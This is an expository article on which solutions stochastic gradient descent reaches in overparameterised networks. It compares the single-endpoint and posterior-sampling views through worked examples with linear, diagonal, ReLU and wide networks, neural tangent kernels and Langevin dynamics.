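# Which solution stochastic gradient descent finds: one optimum or a spread over many

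## The question and the terms it needs

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as an image into an output such as a label. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of worked examples. Modern networks often have far more weights than examples, which researchers call overparameterisation. Infinitely many weight settings then usually fit the examples equally well, but they can give different answers on new inputs. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) asks, "Among all zero-error solutions, which one does gradient descent find?" Some theorists answer that it finds one particular solution, while others answer that it finds something close to a random draw from all of them.

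### What happens in a training run

The loss is a number that measures how badly the outputs miss the training examples. For numerical targets it is often the sum of squared errors,

L(w) = Σ (f_w(x_i) − y_i)²,

where f_w is the function that the network computes with weights w, and x_i and y_i are the i-th input and its target. This loss is zero exactly when the network fits every example. A weight setting that does so is an interpolating solution, and the zero-loss set is the set of all of them. Developers do not usually train large language models to zero loss, so for those models "optimum" is an idealisation.

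A run starts from random weights, the initialisation. At each step SGD takes a small batch B of examples and computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, which is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves a short way in the opposite direction:

w_new = w − η ∇L_B(w).

The number η is the learning rate, and an epoch is one pass through the training set. Each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient on the full set, and this noise can keep the weights moving even when the loss is close to its minimum.

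Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, divide the randomness in training into algorithmic and implementation sources. The algorithmic ones include the initial weights, the order of the batches and any random alteration of the training images. A program draws all of these from a pseudo-random number generator, so one number, the seed, fixes them. Implementation sources lie in the hardware and its software. Computers round their sums, so the order of addition matters. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU) spreads each operation over thousands of parallel threads, and *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) traces differences between GPU types partly to how they divide the work. The effect on a single operation is tiny; *Nondeterminism and Instability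 in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports an output difference of 0.003% in one test. The paper adds that no seed controls this source, and a user can only switch it on or off.

Training amplifies such differences. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that repeated runs on an ordinary processor gave identical predictions once every random choice was the same, but on a GPU the weights of such runs diverged within 100 steps. The variances from the algorithmic sources also do not add up to the total. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) compared one-epoch runs that varied only the initial weights, the data order or the image alterations with runs that varied all three. Varying one source gave 25–40% less variance in test accuracy than varying all three, so the three separate variances sum to roughly twice the total. Holding one source fixed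 therefore removes much less variance than that source produces alone.

### Why the solutions form a surface

Each training example imposes one equation on the weights, f_w(x_i) = y_i. With n weights and d examples, where n is larger than d, we would expect n − d directions to stay free, as in an underdetermined linear system. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves that if the activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its weighted input) is smooth, the zero-loss set is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension n − d, after at most an arbitrarily small change to the data. For a network with a million weights and ten thousand examples, the solutions, if any exist, would form a surface of 990,000 dimensions. At a typical point on the surface, the loss curves upward in d directions and is flat, to second order, in all the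 others.

The set of solutions may be empty. Cooper rules this out only for networks with certain smooth activations and at least as many units in the last hidden layer as there are training examples. Most real networks are not this wide, according to *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), though solutions probably exist at much smaller widths.

The surface's dimension also doesn't determine whether it is connected, meaning that one can move from any solution to any other without the loss rising. The obvious obstacle is that swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different point in weight space that computes the same function. A layer of r units can be ordered in r! ways.

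Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, solve a case small enough to follow by hand. Their network takes one number x and adds up m ReLU units, each with an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight ω. A ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a unit with positive u responds only to positive x and a unit with negative u only to negative x. The network's graph is therefore two straight lines that meet at the origin. The fit is best when the products uω sum to one fixed number over the units with positive u and to another over the units with negative u. This gives two equations for 2m weights, and for large enough m the set of best solutions has dimension 2m − 2.

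With one unit there is no solution, because fitting the data takes both lines. With two units, each must fit one side, and the solutions form two separate pieces according to which unit fits which side. With three or more units the set of solutions is connected, so two units can swap sides without leaving it. Suppose unit A fits the positive side, B fits the negative side, and C has an outgoing weight of zero. C's incoming weight can move to the positive side without changing the function. A's contribution can then shift to C, with the sum of the two held fixed, until A's outgoing weight is zero. A's incoming weight is now free to move to the negative side, where A replaces B in the same way. B then moves to the positive side and replaces C. A and B have now swapped sides, and the function has stayed the same throughout.

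*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version for smooth activations. Suppose a network has just enough units to reach zero loss, and only one solution apart from those made by swapping units within a layer. Its solutions are then isolated points, 24 of them for a single hidden layer of four units. Adding one unit to each layer joins these points into one connected set.

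The width a network needs for its zero-loss set to be connected can depend on the data. Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, considers N training examples and a class of strictly increasing or decreasing activations, which excludes the plain ReLU. If the first hidden layer has N + 1 units and the later layers narrow towards the output, the zero-loss set is connected. If a two-layer network has N hidden units or fewer, the set can be disconnected for some labels. For those labels, the units' outputs on certain examples form a square matrix that must be invertible at every solution. Swapping two units swaps two columns and flips the sign of the determinant, so any continuous path between the two solutions must pass through a point where the determinant is zero and the matrix is not invertible. Having more weights than examples therefore does not guarantee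 a connected zero-loss set, because the layers must also be wide enough.

### Four meanings of "the same optimum"

Whether two runs that both reach zero loss have found the same solution depends on what counts as the same. The strictest standard requires every weight to be equal. This is too strict for most purposes, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. A looser standard requires the weights to be equal only up to symmetry, where a symmetry is a change of weights that leaves the function unchanged. Swaps are symmetries for any activation, but continuous rescaling requires a special kind such as the ReLU, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026). With a ReLU, one can double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weights without changing the output.

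Two networks compute the same function if they give equal outputs on every possible input. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey the cases in which networks that compute the same function must have the same weights, up to symmetry. Under known conditions, this holds for tanh networks, where the symmetries are swaps and sign flips of hidden units. In ReLU networks, weights that no swap or rescaling relates can still give the same function. For example, the unit ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero everywhere when a and b are both 0, and also when a is 0 and b is −1.

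The loosest standard counts two networks as the same solution if they behave the same on stated inputs, such as a fixed test set. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks with two hidden units on XOR, the task of answering "yes" when exactly one of two binary inputs is on. Gradient descent from random starts reached six distinct networks that all solve the task. Judged only on the four training points, they count as one solution, but they form two families that compute different functions on other inputs. The researchers also built networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated patterns of internal activity, so agreement in function does not show that two networks work alike inside.

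### Counting weights and counting functions

"A random solution" can mean a uniform draw over weight settings or a uniform draw over the functions they produce. For example, a toy network has three weights, each either on or off, and its output is on if any weight is on. Seven of the eight weight settings give the function "always on", and one gives "always off". A uniform draw over weight settings therefore returns "always on" with probability 7/8, while a uniform draw over functions returns it with probability 1/2.

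The rule that assigns to each weight setting the function it computes is the parameter-function map. In the toy it sends seven settings to one function, and in real networks the imbalance can be vastly greater. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, define three probabilities on top of this map. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f. Given a training set S, the posterior keeps only the functions that fit S and rescales what remains:

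P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise,

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit. One could in principle sample from this posterior by drawing random weights again and again and keeping the draws that happen to fit.

The probability that SGD ends at f brings in the training process:

P_SGD(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[w_end computes f] · p(w_end | w_start, S) · p(w_start) dw_start dw_end.

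The bracket is 1 if the statement inside it holds and 0 if not, and the middle factor is the probability that a run from w_start finishes at w_end. P_B measures how much of the parameter space computes f, while P_SGD measures how much of it leads to f when SGD starts there. The definitions don't make the two equal, so experiments are needed to tell how close they are.

Mingard and colleagues make these quantities usable with two choices. They treat a function as a list of labels on the training and test inputs, which is the loosest sense of sameness above, and they count an example as fitted when its label is right. A small change in the weights usually leaves correct labels unchanged, so the weights that fit a classification task fill regions with volume. A surface of dimension n − d has no volume in a space of n dimensions, and a random draw would never land exactly on it. With numerical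 targets, one therefore has to allow a small error for the weights that fit to have volume.

### The rival answers

An implicit bias is a training algorithm's tendency, not specified by the loss, to find some solutions rather than others that are equally good. The answers below differ on how much of this bias comes from SGD and what it favours.

- One endpoint whatever the start: every run reaches the same solution. Mingard and colleagues cite a proof by Soudry and colleagues (2018) of this kind for logistic regression, a one-layer classifier, where SGD finds the boundary that keeps the widest margin from the examples.
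- One endpoint per start: the initial weights determine where a run finishes, and different initial weights can lead to different solutions. In linear least squares, for instance, gradient descent that starts away from the origin ends at the solution nearest to where it began.
- Volume-weighted sampling: over many random starts, SGD reaches interpolating solutions in proportion to the parameter space they occupy, measured by the initialisation distribution. In symbols, P_SGD(f|S) = P_B(f|S).
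- Equal chances for every fitting function: each function that agrees with the training data is as likely as any other, however few weight settings produce it.

If a network is flexible enough to produce every labelling of 100 test images in two classes, 2¹⁰⁰ labellings agree with the training data. If all were equally likely, each test label would be a coin toss and average test accuracy would be 50%. Trained networks do far better than that on ordinary data, so some functions that fit the training data must be more likely than others, whether because of the parameter-function map or SGD.

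The start of each run can determine its endpoint even when the endpoints of many runs follow volume-weighted sampling. Suppose that in the toy example both functions fit the training data, and that training stops as soon as the data fit. Every run then stops where it began, so the start completely determines the endpoint. Over many random starts, 7/8 of the runs end at "always on", which exactly matches volume-weighted sampling.

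Volume-weighted sampling can resemble convergence to a single endpoint. If one function fills nearly all of the volume of weight space that fits the training data, almost every run will end at that function, though the weights will still differ from run to run.

The claim about starts also depends on what counts as the start. On deterministic hardware, the seed always determines the endpoint because it fixes every random choice in the run. It is an empirical question whether the initial weights alone determine the endpoint when the data order can vary.

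## Models in which the endpoint can be computed

In linear regression the initial weights alone determine where SGD finishes, whatever the order of the data. The model predicts w·x, the sum of each input number times its weight. Suppose the training set is a single example, x = (1, 2) with target y = 5. Every w with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits it, so the zero-loss set is a straight line. For the loss ½(w·x − 5)², the gradient is (w·x − 5)x, always a multiple of (1, 2). Gradient descent can therefore move the weights only along that direction, and it stops where this path meets the line of solutions:

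w_end = w_start + x (y − w_start·x) / |x|².

Stochastic gradient descent started at (0, 0) ends at (1, 2), and started at (2, 0) it ends at (2.6, 1.2). Both runs move in the direction (1, 2), which is perpendicular to the line of solutions, so each endpoint is the solution nearest to its start.

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) prove in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* that, for any number of examples, if gradient descent on a linear model converges to zero loss, it converges to the fitting solution closest to its start in straight-line distance. The same reasoning covers SGD. Each step adds multiples of the batch's inputs to the weights, so the weights stay in the set of points reachable from the start by adding multiples of training inputs. That set contains only one fitting solution, because any two fitting solutions differ by a vector perpendicular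 to every training input. The batch order and learning rate therefore affect the route and speed of a run that reaches zero loss, but not the solution it finds.

### Random starts in the linear model

Now suppose the starting weights w₁ and w₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The start has one component along x and another parallel to the line of solutions. Gradient descent replaces the first with the value that fits the data and leaves the second unchanged. Conditioning the prior on w·x = 5 has the same effect, because the two components of a standard normal draw are independent, so fixing the first doesn't change the distribution of the second. Volume-weighted sampling is therefore exact in this model, and both procedures give a normal distribution with mean (1, 2) and covariance I − xxᵀ/5, where I is the identity matrix.

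Matthews and colleagues described this equivalence in 2017 under the name "sample-then-optimise". Statisticians can use it to sample from a posterior without a special sampling algorithm, by drawing a random starting point and then minimising the loss. If the targets contain noise, they must also randomly perturb the targets and penalise distance from the starting point.

The equivalence no longer holds when the weights have unequal prior variances. Let w₁ have variance 4 and w₂ variance 1. The conditioned prior now has mean (2.5, 1.25), because a large w₁ is more likely than a large w₂. The gradient doesn't depend on the prior variances, so the mean endpoint of gradient descent stays at (1, 2). Along the line of solutions, the endpoints have variance 3.4, while the conditioned prior has variance 2.5.

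A change of variables restores the match. Suppose w₁ = 2v₁, where v₁ has variance 1, and gradient descent runs on v₁ and w₂. Starting from zero, it ends at v₁ = 1.25 and w₂ = 1.25, which is w = (2.5, 1.25). The change affects only the variables that gradient descent updates, so the model can still express the same functions, with the same prior over them. Even for linear models, then, whether training produces samples from the posterior depends on how the initialisation relates to the parameterisation.

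### Classifiers that forget their start

Logistic regression uses the score w·x to choose between two labels. For an example with the label "yes", its loss is log(1 + e^(−w·x)), which falls towards zero as the score rises without reaching it. If some weights classify every training example correctly, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, so only their direction can converge. By the theorem of Soudry and colleagues mentioned earlier, this direction converges from any starting point to the one with the widest margin, called the maximum-margin direction.

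This happens because examples with high scores have tiny gradients. As the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary contribute nearly all of each update and eventually determine the direction of the weights. The initial weights remain in the sum, but they stay fixed while the sum grows, so they affect its direction less and less.

This forgetting can be extremely slow. With a single training example, x = (1, 2) labelled "yes", the maximum-margin direction is (1, 2) itself. Weights that start at (2, 0) move in the direction (1, 2). Under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, they reach (4, 4) at about time 33,000 and (6, 8) at about time 700 million, where time corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Even at (6, 8), the direction of the weights is about ten degrees from its limit. A run of realistic length can therefore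 classify its data perfectly and still end with a direction that depends on where the weights started.

### Two weights multiplied together

Neural networks differ from both of these models because they multiply weights by one another. The smallest example is the network f(x) = abx with the training example x = 1, y = 1. Its loss is (ab − 1)²/2, and its zero-loss set is the hyperbola ab = 1. Under gradient flow the weights change at the rates

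da/dt = −(ab − 1)b and db/dt = −(ab − 1)a.

Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b makes their right-hand sides equal, so a² and b² change by equal amounts and a² − b² stays constant. For a run that starts at (2, 0), this constant is 4. Together with ab = 1, this gives a² = 2 + √5, so the run ends near (2.06, 0.49). The hyperbola ab = 1 has two branches, and the sign of a + b, which also never changes, determines which one the run reaches.

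The solution nearest to (2, 0) is about (2.11, 0.47), so the rule from linear regression no longer holds exactly. The endpoint now also depends on the learning rate. Each step of finite size η multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², which pulls the two weights towards equal size. From (2, 0) with η = 0.4, gradient descent ends near (1.83, 0.55). Adding new noise to the targets at each step would also make the weights drift along the hyperbola, an effect covered by the theory of gradient noise.

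The starting point and the learning rate determine which of these endpoints training reaches, but all of them compute the same function, f(x) = x.

Larger networks can have conserved quantities too. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose hidden units square their weighted inputs. A "student" network learns from targets generated by a fixed "teacher" network. Rotating the student's hidden units into one another doesn't change its output, so the solutions form a continuous surface, which has 12 dimensions when the student has six hidden units and the teacher has three.

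The student sees each example once. For very long random inputs and a very small learning rate, the overlaps between the weight vectors of student and teacher follow deterministic equations. Bocchi and colleagues find that a matrix computed from these overlaps stays constant throughout training, and they use it to identify the endpoint as the zero-error solution nearest to the start. They checked this by solving the equations numerically. The run from the start used for the prediction converged to the predicted solution, while runs from other random starts reached zero error at other solutions. The nearest-solution rule holds here, unlike in the two-weight model, but every solution again computes the same function.

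### Diagonal linear networks

In a diagonal linear network, the choice among solutions changes the function. The network predicts β·x, as in linear regression, but each coefficient is a product of weights or a difference of such products, for example β_i = u_i² − v_i². Gradient descent adjusts u and v instead of β.

Return to the example x = (1, 2), y = 5, and start every u_i and v_i at the same value α. The coefficients then start at (0, 0) for every α. Under gradient flow each weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so growth feeds on itself and the coefficient with the larger input pulls ahead. The solution is

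β_i = 2α² sinh(x_i s),

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, nearly linear for small arguments and exponential for large ones, and s rises from zero until the data fit. Solving for the endpoint gives:

| Initial weights α | Final coefficients (β₁, β₂) |
|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) |

With large initial weights, the network reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squares (the minimum-ℓ2 solution), which is also where plain linear regression ends from (0, 0). With small initial weights, it approaches (0, 2.5), which has the smallest sum of absolute values (the minimum-ℓ1 solution). Minimum-ℓ1 solutions are usually sparse, meaning that most of their coefficients are zero. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) uses this dependence on initial scale to tune the bias of training. As the scale rises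 from zero to infinity, the quantity that the endpoint minimises moves continuously from ℓ1-like to ℓ2-like. The four starts in the table all compute the zero function but lead to different learned functions, so the function a network computes at initialisation is not enough to predict the one it will learn.

The relative sizes of the initial weights can matter as much as their overall scale. In a three-layer version with β_i = u_i³ and positive initial weights, gradient flow reduces 1/u_i at a rate proportional to x_i, and u_i grows rapidly as 1/u_i nears zero. If both weights start at 0.001, the second coefficient grows rapidly first, because its input is twice as large, and the network ends near (0, 2.5). If u₁ starts at 0.003 and u₂ at 0.001, the first coefficient does so first and the network ends near (5, 0). For tiny initial weights, which coefficient grows rapidly first depends on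 whether u₁ starts at more than twice u₂.

Both endpoints are sparse, but they use different inputs, so they give different predictions on new data. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut describe the general pattern as a weighted ℓ1 penalty. In networks with three or more layers, coefficients that start smaller are penalised more heavily, and the endpoint comes close to minimising the total penalty. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) likewise proves that deep diagonal networks and general two-layer ones minimise a modified ℓ1 norm in the limit as the initial weights approach zero.

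Volume-weighted sampling clearly fails to predict where training ends in this three-layer model. Suppose u₁ and u₂ start as the absolute values of independent normal draws with the same tiny spread. In about 30% of draws u₁ is more than twice u₂, so about 30% of runs end near (5, 0) and the rest near (0, 2.5). The prior probability of a weight setting falls steeply with u₁² + u₂², which is about 2.92 at (5, 0) and 1.84 at (0, 2.5). The posterior, which conditions this prior on fitting the example with a small error allowed, therefore puts nearly all of its probability near (0, 2.5) and almost none near (5, 0).

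### Step size and batch noise in diagonal networks

The results so far for diagonal networks assume infinitely small steps. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut extend the analysis to gradient descent and SGD with finite steps, for any number of layers. They require step sizes below an explicit bound and equal initial weights across the layers, and they work out the SGD case for networks with non-negative coefficients. Under these conditions, the run converges to a solution that fits the data, the same one gradient flow would have reached from a slightly different starting point. The difference between the two starting points is at most proportional to the largest step size, so it vanishes as the steps shrink.

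In SGD, the shift depends on the gradients of the batches along the way, so the order of the data can affect the endpoint, unlike in linear regression. With a small enough learning rate, though, runs from the same starting point finish close together whatever order the batches come in.

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut conclude that larger steps do not directly promote sparsity, even though they act like a smaller initialisation, which favours sparse solutions. The shift in effective initialisation is largest for the coefficients that move most during training, which are mostly the ones that end up non-zero, and it raises the penalty on those coefficients. The effect of step size also depends on batch noise. García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, review earlier theory on sparse regression in which large steps systematically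 improve the solutions of SGD and harm those of gradient descent.

Their own theorem covers SGD that draws a fresh normally distributed example at every step, with a step size that doesn't have to be small. As the number of weights grows, summary quantities such as the loss and the average curvature follow a deterministic curve that is the same in nearly every run. Solving an equation for this curve can therefore replace averaging over many runs of SGD. The theorem covers only these summaries, so two runs may still have different weights.

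### Hidden units that line up with the target

Diagonal networks are still linear in their inputs. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, prove a result for ordinary SGD on a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_j ReLU(w_j·x).

The target is a positive multiple of θ·x, where θ is a vector of length 1. Two ReLU units, one pointing along θ and the other along −θ, are enough to represent it because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. With exactly two units, this is the only exact solution, up to swapping the units and rescaling their weights.

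With four or more units, there are infinitely many other solutions. One construction places a pair of opposite units along each of two directions that lie at equal angles on either side of θ. Each pair computes a linear function, and the components perpendicular to θ cancel when the two functions are added, which leaves a multiple of θ·x. The angle can be anything below 90 degrees. The gradient on every example is zero at all of these solutions, so SGD would stay at any of them if it started there.

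Tsikouras and colleagues prove that SGD from a sufficiently small initialisation turns every hidden unit until it points almost exactly along θ or −θ, depending on the sign of the unit's outgoing weight a_j. SGD brings the network's error close to zero without ending near any of these tilted solutions.

The alignment happens early, while the network's output is still negligible. For normally distributed inputs, the target's average pull on w_j has a fixed direction, along θ or −θ, whatever the direction of w_j. The size of a_j and the component of w_j in the favoured direction each grow at a rate proportional to the other. Their average, G_j, therefore grows exponentially, while the difference between them shrinks. The component of w_j perpendicular to the favoured direction stays near its initial size, so the growing component soon becomes much larger and the unit turns towards the favoured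 direction. In a later phase the aligned units grow until the network fits the target, and most of the proof goes into showing that this growth doesn't undo the alignment.

The starting weights still determine how much each unit contributes. By the end of the early phase, a unit's strength |a_j||w_j| is nearly proportional to the square of its initial G_j. Units with the same sign then grow at almost the same rate, so their relative strengths barely change. Suppose two such units start with weights of equal size, one pointing along its favoured direction and the other at right angles to it. The first has twice the initial G of the second, so it ends up about four times as strong.

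The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the target is linear and free of noise, and the network has no bias terms.
- SGD uses one randomly chosen example per step from a fixed training set and trains both layers at once. Its constant learning rate is very small, shrinking roughly as the cube of the desired error ε.
- The initial strength of each unit is proportional to ε⁴, and the sizes of the initial weights differ by at most a quarter.
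- Each sign of outgoing weight belongs to at least a quarter of the units, and no unit starts more than 120 degrees from its favoured direction. A random draw made without knowledge of θ satisfies these conditions with high probability if the inputs are long enough and the network is wide enough.

The guarantee also covers a finite stopping time, not what happens if training continues, and larger initial weights and richer targets remain open.

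The predictions agreed well with experiments on fixed sets of 2,000 examples. In a network with 1,000 units and two-dimensional inputs, every unit was within 0.05 radians (about three degrees) of its favoured direction at step 3,540, but the error on new data did not fall below one millionth until step 6,440. Tsikouras and colleagues then trained networks of 4, 16 and 64 units on 20-dimensional inputs, 20 times each. At every width, the logarithms of the final shares correlated at 0.948 or higher with the values predicted from the initial weights.

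In this setting the initial weights nearly determine the final ones, even though SGD picks its examples at random, because the learning rate is so small that the randomness averages out over many steps. But every start that meets the assumptions leads to the same final function, up to a small error. The initial weights affect only how the computation of that function is divided among the hidden units.

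### Very wide networks

When a hidden layer is very wide, the linear case returns in another form. Take the same ReLU network, but draw all its initial weights from a standard normal distribution, so that they are no longer small. With a huge number of units, training has to change each weight only slightly to fit the data. The network then stays close to its linear approximation around the start:

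f_w(x) ≈ f_start(x) + ∇f_start(x)·(w − w_start).

Lee, Xiao and colleagues showed in 2019 that wide networks of any depth train in this way if the learning rate is small enough. The nearest-solution result then applies, and for a single training example (x, y) it gives the output at a new input x′:

f_end(x′) = f_start(x′) + [Θ(x′, x) / Θ(x, x)] (y − f_start(x)).

Here Θ(x′, x) is the product ∇f_start(x′)·∇f_start(x), called the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a training step on x changes the output at x′. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel is the same for every random start, so the randomness in f_end comes only from the initial outputs.

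The Bayesian posterior depends on a different kernel. Over random initial weights, the outputs of an infinitely wide network follow a joint normal distribution called the neural network Gaussian process. Its covariance K(x′, x) measures how strongly the initial outputs at x′ and x vary together. Conditioning this distribution on fitting the example gives an average prediction of y·K(x′, x)/K(x, x), while the average over trained networks is y·Θ(x′, x)/Θ(x, x). An explanatory series by RBC Borealis, the research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada, makes the same distinction, linking gradient descent to the tangent kernel and the Bayesian approach to the Gaussian process.

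For the one-hidden-layer ReLU network, we can calculate how much the predictions differ. Let x and x′ have length 1 and lie at right angles, and let the target at x be 1. The covariance K is 0.5 between x and itself and about 0.159 between x and x′. The corresponding values of Θ are 1 and about 0.159. The mean prediction at x′ is therefore 0.32 for the posterior and 0.16 for the trained networks. The variances are closer, about 0.449 and 0.462 respectively. So the outputs of trained networks have a normal distribution over random starts that differs from the posterior.

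The gap comes from training the hidden weights. If we freeze them and train only the outgoing weights, the model is linear in the trained weights, which have a standard normal prior, so Θ equals K and the match with the posterior is exact. Training the hidden weights as well adds a term to Θ that K does not have. As in the regression example with variances 4 and 1, the prior and the gradient then give different relative importance to the same directions.

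In 2020, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh proposed a correction that adds a fixed random function to each network before training, chosen so that the covariance of the initial outputs equals Θ. The trained networks are then draws from a posterior, but its prior has covariance Θ instead of K. Experiments that count functions can test how much the original gap affects classification, where only the predicted labels matter.

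These formulas hold only while the weights stay close to their initial values. The weights of the diagonal network also stay close when α is large, and the table above shows how far the endpoint can move when α is small. Zhao warns that a theorem for this regime may explain why very wide networks train successfully without explaining how networks learn features, the internal representations that hidden units develop during training.

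## What the noise in stochastic gradient descent changes

In the models above, the order of the data had little or no effect on where training ended. Most of those results assume a linear model or a very small learning rate, and they cover training only until the model fits the data. Over longer runs, batch noise can move the weights along the zero-loss set. Theorists have long asked whether this noise makes SGD sample from the posterior.

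The noise comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples. Suppose a model predicts wx from a single number x, and both training examples have x = 1, with targets 0 and 2. The average loss is lowest at w = 1, where one example has gradient +1 and the other −1. With one example per batch, an SGD step from there moves the weight up or down by the learning rate η, so the weight never settles. If both targets are 1, both gradients are zero at w = 1 and the weight stays there.

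Let the loss on example i be ½r_i², where the residual r_i = f_w(x_i) − y_i is the network's error on that example. The example's gradient is then r_i ∇f_w(x_i). Stochastic gradient descent averages these gradients over a batch of B randomly chosen examples. The expected value of this average is the full gradient, and its variance is proportional to 1/B, so larger batches have less noise.

### Equal noise in every direction

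Langevin dynamics is a method from physics that adds random noise of the same strength in every direction to each gradient step:

w_new = w − η∇L(w) + √(2ηT) z.

Here z is a vector of independent standard normal draws, and the temperature T sets the strength of the noise. With small steps and enough time, the probability density of the weights approaches a multiple of exp(−L(w)/T), wherever the weights start. This distribution is called stationary because further steps leave it unchanged. If T = 1 and L is the negative logarithm of the product of the prior density and the likelihood of the data, the stationary distribution is the posterior. In 2011, Welling and Teh proposed a practical version, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which uses batch gradients and adds enough noise to outweigh the batch noise.

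We can check the claim for one weight w with loss L = hw²/2, where h is the curvature. Each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate, and adds noise with variance 2ηT. The weight's variance v stops changing when v = (1 − ηh)²v + 2ηT, which gives v ≈ T/h for small η. A normal distribution with mean zero and variance T/h has density proportional to exp(−hw²/(2T)), which is exp(−L/T).

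*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) uses a quadratic loss with many weights to show why the noise must be equal in all directions. If two weights with curvatures 10 and 1 both start from a standard normal distribution, gradient flow without noise shrinks them by factors of e^(−10t) and e^(−t). At time 1 the spread of the second weight is about 8,100 times that of the first, and the ratio keeps growing. Langevin dynamics instead settles at the posterior's ratio of √10, about 3.2.

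Now suppose the noise variance is proportional to the curvature. The steep direction then has ten times the noise variance, which offsets its stronger pull towards the minimum, and both weights settle at the same variance. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) become equally likely even though their losses are 5 and 0.5, so the stationary distribution is no longer a function of the loss.

### Where SGD departs from Langevin dynamics

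Batch noise in real training is much closer to this uneven case. Near a good fit, the curvature in a given direction is roughly the average squared rate at which the outputs f_w(x_i) change along it. The noise variance is the same average with each example's term multiplied by r_i², so if the residuals have similar sizes, the noise is strongest in the directions where the curvature is highest. The noise also depends on position, because the residuals do. A random walk spends less time in regions where its steps are larger, so the weights tend to collect where the noise is weak, even when the loss there is no lower.

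At an interpolating solution, every residual is zero, so the batch noise is zero too. A run that reaches such a solution stops there and cannot visit others, as in the one-weight model with two equal targets. With the logistic loss, the noise shrinks as the fit improves but never reaches zero.

Even with ideal noise, a run may take far too long to become independent of its starting point. In the two-weight model, the path with the lowest peak loss between the two branches of the hyperbola crosses the origin, where the loss is ½. Under Langevin dynamics, the typical time to cross grows roughly as exp(1/(2T)), which is about 22,000 at T = 0.05 and about 5 × 10²¹ at T = 0.01.

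Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably does not sample from the posterior. They note that SGLD does in principle, but only with unrealistically long runs. They defend a weaker claim, that the probability of ending in each low-loss region is proportional to that region's prior volume, even if the distribution within the region does not match the posterior. In their account, the random start spreads runs across regions in these proportions, and the optimiser only has to preserve them. The claim cannot be tested in the quadratic model, which has only one region.

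### Which limit comes first

A theorem about SGD "with vanishing noise" can describe either of two different procedures. We can see both in the two-weight model under Langevin dynamics if we add a weak penalty on large weights, which acts as the prior. Without the penalty there is no stationary distribution, because the hyperbola is infinitely long. If we fix the training time and let the noise and the penalty go to zero, the run becomes gradient flow, which goes from (2, 0) to about (2.06, 0.49). If we fix the noise and let the time go to infinity, the run spends half its time near each branch, wherever it starts. If we then reduce the noise, the distribution narrows around the two branches but stays evenly split between them.

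Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, take the limits in an explicit order. They study a network that averages the outputs of many ReLU units, trained with added normal noise and weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. They use a 2018 theorem by Mei and colleagues, in which the width first goes to infinity while the step size goes to zero, and only then does the training time go to infinity. Under this theorem, the mix of hidden units converges to a unique stationary distribution that does not depend on the initial weights.

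That distribution describes the units inside one infinitely wide network, not a spread over many possible networks. Every run therefore ends at the same function, wherever it starts.

Liang and colleagues then let the added noise go to zero. They prove that the limiting function is piecewise linear and that the hidden units line up along at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups, one of which may be empty. For ten points in general position in a plane, the bound is 91 directions, however wide the network. In their illustration, the units of a 1,000-unit network trained by SGD with weight decay collapsed onto a small number of directions.

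The resulting function need not be the simplest one that fits. For the examples (−10, 2) and (10, 2), a horizontal line fits perfectly, but the limiting function bends near x = 0. Because the inputs are so large, sloping terms with small weights can reach a height of 2 with a smaller weight decay penalty than a constant term can.

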